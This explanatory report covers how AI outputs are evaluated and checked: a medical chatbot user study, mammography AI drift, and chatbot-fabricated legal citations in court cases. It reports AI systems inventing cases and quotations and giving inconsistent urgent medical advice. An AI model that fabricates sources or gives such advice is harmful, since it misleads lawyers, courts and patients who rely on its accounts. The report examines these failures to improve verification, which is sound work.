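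The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

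The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Doctors ask questions to fill such gaps, since patients may not know which symptoms matter.

Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. Their trouble choosing is not surprising, since people also rate wrong medical answers almost as highly as right ones.

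Sometimes the model was at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the models working alone received a tidy case description written by doctors. Real patients have no such description, so the 94.9% is weak evidence of how useful a chatbot would be to them.

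The usual substitutes for testing with people did not reveal the problem. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right. The researchers also had language models play patients in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

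Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their percentages don't describe today's chatbots. Newer models may ask better questions and give more consistent advice. But a developer who wants to claim that these models help patients still has to test them with people.

### When the model changes faster than the trial

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. The trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but by the time the final results came out, the developer had released version 2.1. If every update needed another five-year trial, patients would always get old software.

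A quicker approach is to run the new version on stored images from patients whose outcomes are known. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, did this with 117,709 Norwegian screenings. Version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The update therefore mainly improved detection of cancers radiologists were already finding.

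Small overall changes can hide larger changes underneath. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the highest score and 24 moved down from it. Version 2.1 also gave its highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake. A test on old images can show a hospital that an update needs closer study, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to those scores.

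The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, made some updates easier to approve in final guidance issued in August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its product. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time, but some other changes still need a new application.

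Such a plan suits a mammography program whose developers expect to retrain it on images from new machines. A plan for a general chatbot would be harder to write, because its developers may not know in advance how the next version will behave.

### When the patients or machines change

A system can also become less accurate without any update. In 2023, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had used images from about seven years earlier to set its threshold for recalling women. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

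The AI was still good at ranking mammograms by risk, but the old threshold no longer suited the images. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The equipment may have contributed to the problem. In the team's earlier test on stored images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer.

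*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested a different AI system with separate thresholds for three machines. These thresholds reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but radiologists would still have had at least twice as many cases to discuss as under the existing system.

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that starting to use AI is "merely" a matter of adding software to existing IT systems. The London results suggest that hospitals should also expect to adjust the threshold. Lång has elsewhere called for continuous monitoring, which would help hospitals notice when the threshold needs adjusting again.

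Monitoring reveals excessive recalls within weeks, as it did in London, but missed cancers may take years to appear. Screening found cancers in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London analysis. If the AI's sensitivity to such cancers had fallen from 90% to 80%, it would have missed about seven more, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A screening programme that uses AI to reduce second readings could get an earlier warning by having two radiologists read a random sample of the mammograms that only one would normally read. Because cancer is rare among women the AI rates as low-risk, the sample would have to be large, which would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

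## Factual and legal answers: checking against sources

A missed cancer may take years to come to light, but someone who gets a factual answer from a chatbot can often check it the same afternoon by finding the source behind it. A full source check asks four things:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the answer claims?
3. Is it reliable and up to date?
4. Did the answer leave out anything that would change the conclusion?

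The first step can take seconds, but the last has no clear end point because nobody can look up a list of what an answer left out.

### A case that did not exist

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed cases showing that a bankruptcy could stop the clock, and he asked ChatGPT. The brief that followed in March 2023 cited this decision:

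*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The reference is to a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. That court's clerk confirmed that the court had never made such a decision. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York judge P. Kevin Castel noted that the page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court.

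Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He assumed that ChatGPT had got it from somewhere and that it might be unpublished, and told the judge, "I just never thought it could be made up." The colleague who signed the brief had read none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years, and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, so neither lawyer had any evidence that the cases were real.

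When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers sent excerpts. ChatGPT had written those too, according to French lawyer Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about invented material. The *Varghese* excerpt began with one man's wrongful death, then switched to another man, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

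Searching for a case by name alone is not enough to verify a citation. The fake *Varghese* decision cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, and the Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996. But the real case is not at the page ChatGPT gave and has nothing to do with bankruptcy.

Asking the same system to fix its mistakes is no better than asking it for copies of the sources it cited. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a law clerk in Louisiana spotted invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions they came from.

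### A real case that says the opposite

In February 2026, the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief that AI had mostly or entirely written. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed 16 suspect quotations and five other serious misstatements. One concerned this case:

*Lewis v. Brown & Root, Inc.*, 711 F.2d 1287 (5th Cir. 1983)

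According to the brief, the court in *Lewis* had reversed a penalty against a lawyer because there was no evidence of bad intent. *Lewis* exists, so the citation passes the first step, but it fails the second because the court upheld the penalty.

Westlaw's AI tool made the same kind of mistake in the Stanford test. According to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a quick skim of the case may not reveal the mistake, because the case may well deal with a related area of law.

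If the brief had described *Lewis* correctly, the third step would be to check whether the case was still good law, since a later court might have overruled it or Congress might have changed the statute. Lawyers do this with citators, which are tools that list the later decisions that mention a case.

The fourth step would have turned up a January 2026 decision in which the Fifth Circuit threw out a penalty that a lower court had imposed under the same statute as in *Lewis*. The statute covers only lawyers who drag out a case, and the false claims in this one came to light too early to prolong it. If a chatbot were asked whether courts can penalise a lawyer under this statute, an answer that described *Lewis* accurately but left out the newer decision would be properly sourced but misleading.

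The side whose brief contained invented quotations won the appeal in the January decision. A bad citation removes one support for an argument, but the conclusion may still be right.

### What the court records show

Charlotin's database mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

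The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in US filings. Of these, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have missed nearly half of these errors. The true share of subtle errors may be higher, since judges can spot a nonexistent case more easily than a misdescribed one.

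Failures at the third step seem rare in the records. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) counts a little over 30 instances of outdated advice and 15 of repealed laws, compared with about 1,500 of invented case law. It lists no category for answers that omit a decisive case, and a court would have trouble spotting such an omission unless the other side pointed it out.

That article's headline is itself alarmist. The article reports roughly 1,800 cases worldwide, and LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. In February, Elrod gave a figure of 239, counting only lawyers in the United States.

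Elrod also wrote that the problem was getting worse, which was a fair reading at the time, but the number of cases logged per quarter has since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions, but the decline began early enough in the year that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

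Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, but the count is certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many fabrications go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI's help, so the database cannot show how often such filings contain fabrications.

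Invented references also appear in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained at least 146,932 invented ones. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, that repeated old tests on 20 models. The newest almost never cited a nonexistent academic source, a large improvement over older models. Invented references can still accumulate if more people use AI and some of them use older models. As fake sources become rarer, confirming that a source exists becomes a weaker check, because a larger share of the remaining errors will involve real sources.

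### How often people check

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations recorded up to 2025. Each exchange was an answer followed by the user's next message. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

Among those answers, 31.9% contained language that invoked an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", and only 1.33% contained an explicit link. The first figure is probably too high. In a small sample of software-flagged answers that the researchers checked, about two-thirds did invoke an authority, which would lower the share to about 21%. The second figure counts only links that survived in the saved records, so users may have seen more. Even so, the gap is large, and an answer that just mentions "experts" gives the reader no source to check.

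Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users challenged at least 70% of the answers they replied to.

The transcripts don't record clicks on links or browsing elsewhere, so the 28.7% does not measure how often people verified an answer. A user who opened a source, confirmed the answer and asked something else would count as having accepted it without question. A user who found an error by checking elsewhere and came back with the right date would count as disputing the answer. A user who left to check and never returned would not count at all, because the study required a reply.

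The figure also includes people who only asked the chatbot "Are you sure?", which does not verify the answer. The true rate of verification could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

### Do links help?

A checking aid is useful if it widens the gap between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* includes an experiment that measured both. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a supposed AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

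| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though people still accepted 68% of the wrong ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

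Most people never opened a link. In the quarter of cases where someone did, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When people saw links but didn't open them, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. Careful people may be more likely to click, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also unusually good, because the researchers had confirmed that they were real and relevant, and worse links would presumably help less.

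The experiment also included some wrong answers that contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the consistent wrong ones. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how people would have treated right answers that contradicted themselves. The contradictions occurred in answers to only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

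### Putting the evidence on the page

People read more evidence when it is easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Participants could click to open two documents behind each verdict on the same screen. They could then use the verdict or do more research. This time, 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

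To test whether explanations helped, the researchers showed one group an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third neither. Overall, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The gap was between 37 and 39 percentage points in all three groups, so neither explanation improved people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But people who got an explanation opened fewer documents.

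Participants said they used the documents more than any other information. That does not prove that the documents improved their judgement, because every group had them. A fourth group without documents would have shown whether they helped.

Warren and colleagues also left out where the documents came from, so that participants wouldn't judge them by reputation. Several participants complained about this, and some guessed at a document's reliability from whether it contained statistics. A document with invented statistics would seem reliable to them too, so a tool that hides its sources makes the third step of a check harder.

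### Full text, extracts or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check answers that an AI had supposedly drawn from articles about threatened animals. One group of 54 people got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third got an AI-written explanation. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report how often each group was correct and how often it accepted an answer. From those two figures one can work out roughly how many right and wrong answers each group accepted:

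| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 38 points |

The paragraphs saved time without making people better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI explanations saved more time, but people who read them missed far more errors. Most of the answers were right, so the missed errors had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy was 86% with the full article and 81% with the explanations, a difference that was not significant.

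The study's design probably made the explanations look more harmful than they need to be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was correct. A tool that presented arguments for and against each answer might do less harm.

Whether the paragraphs are enough depends on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the type of aid made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did best with the full article, although its lead over the paragraphs was not statistically significant. A reader can use an extract to confirm that an article names a threat to a bird, but not to check that the answer lists every threat in the article. By the cost rule for checks, the extra 13 seconds are easily worth it when a conservation plan will depend on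 the list.

### Answers that no source can settle

Source checks work best on questions of fact. In *How to know if you can trust an AI's answer*, university librarian Leo Lo (2026) sorts AI answers into four overlapping types: factual, interpretive, constructive and strategic. Chatbots write all four in the same fluent style, so readers can easily mistake one type for another.

The date a university opened is a fact a reader can look up. Deciding how much screen time is too much for a teenager takes interpretation, though the question looks similar. When Lo asked Google, the AI answer gave a limit of two hours, then added that the quality of screen use matters more. The American Academy of Pediatrics gives no exact limit for teenagers. Even if every source behind such an answer is real and accurately described, another careful reader could choose different evidence and reach a different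 conclusion.

Lo suggests asking the system, "What is the strongest evidence for a different conclusion?" This question is a good way to begin the fourth step of a source check, though the reply needs checking too.

Legal answers often mix fact and interpretation. Anyone can confirm that the court in *Lewis* upheld a penalty, but lawyers may disagree about how far its reasoning extends to a new case.

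Constructive answers are things the AI makes, such as a cover letter or a lesson plan. There is no single correct version, and a well-reasoned one can still be wrong for the person who asked. If the café owner asks for a letter to her landlord, she can check its dates and clause numbers against the lease. But she has to judge, from knowing him, whether a firm tone will win her a lower rent or annoy him.

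Lo warns that a strategic document can be beautifully written but untrue. Suppose an AI gives the owner a plan for opening a second café. She can look up the rents and population figures it quotes, and has good reason to reject the plan if they are wrong. But even if they are all correct, she won't know how many people will buy coffee there next year.
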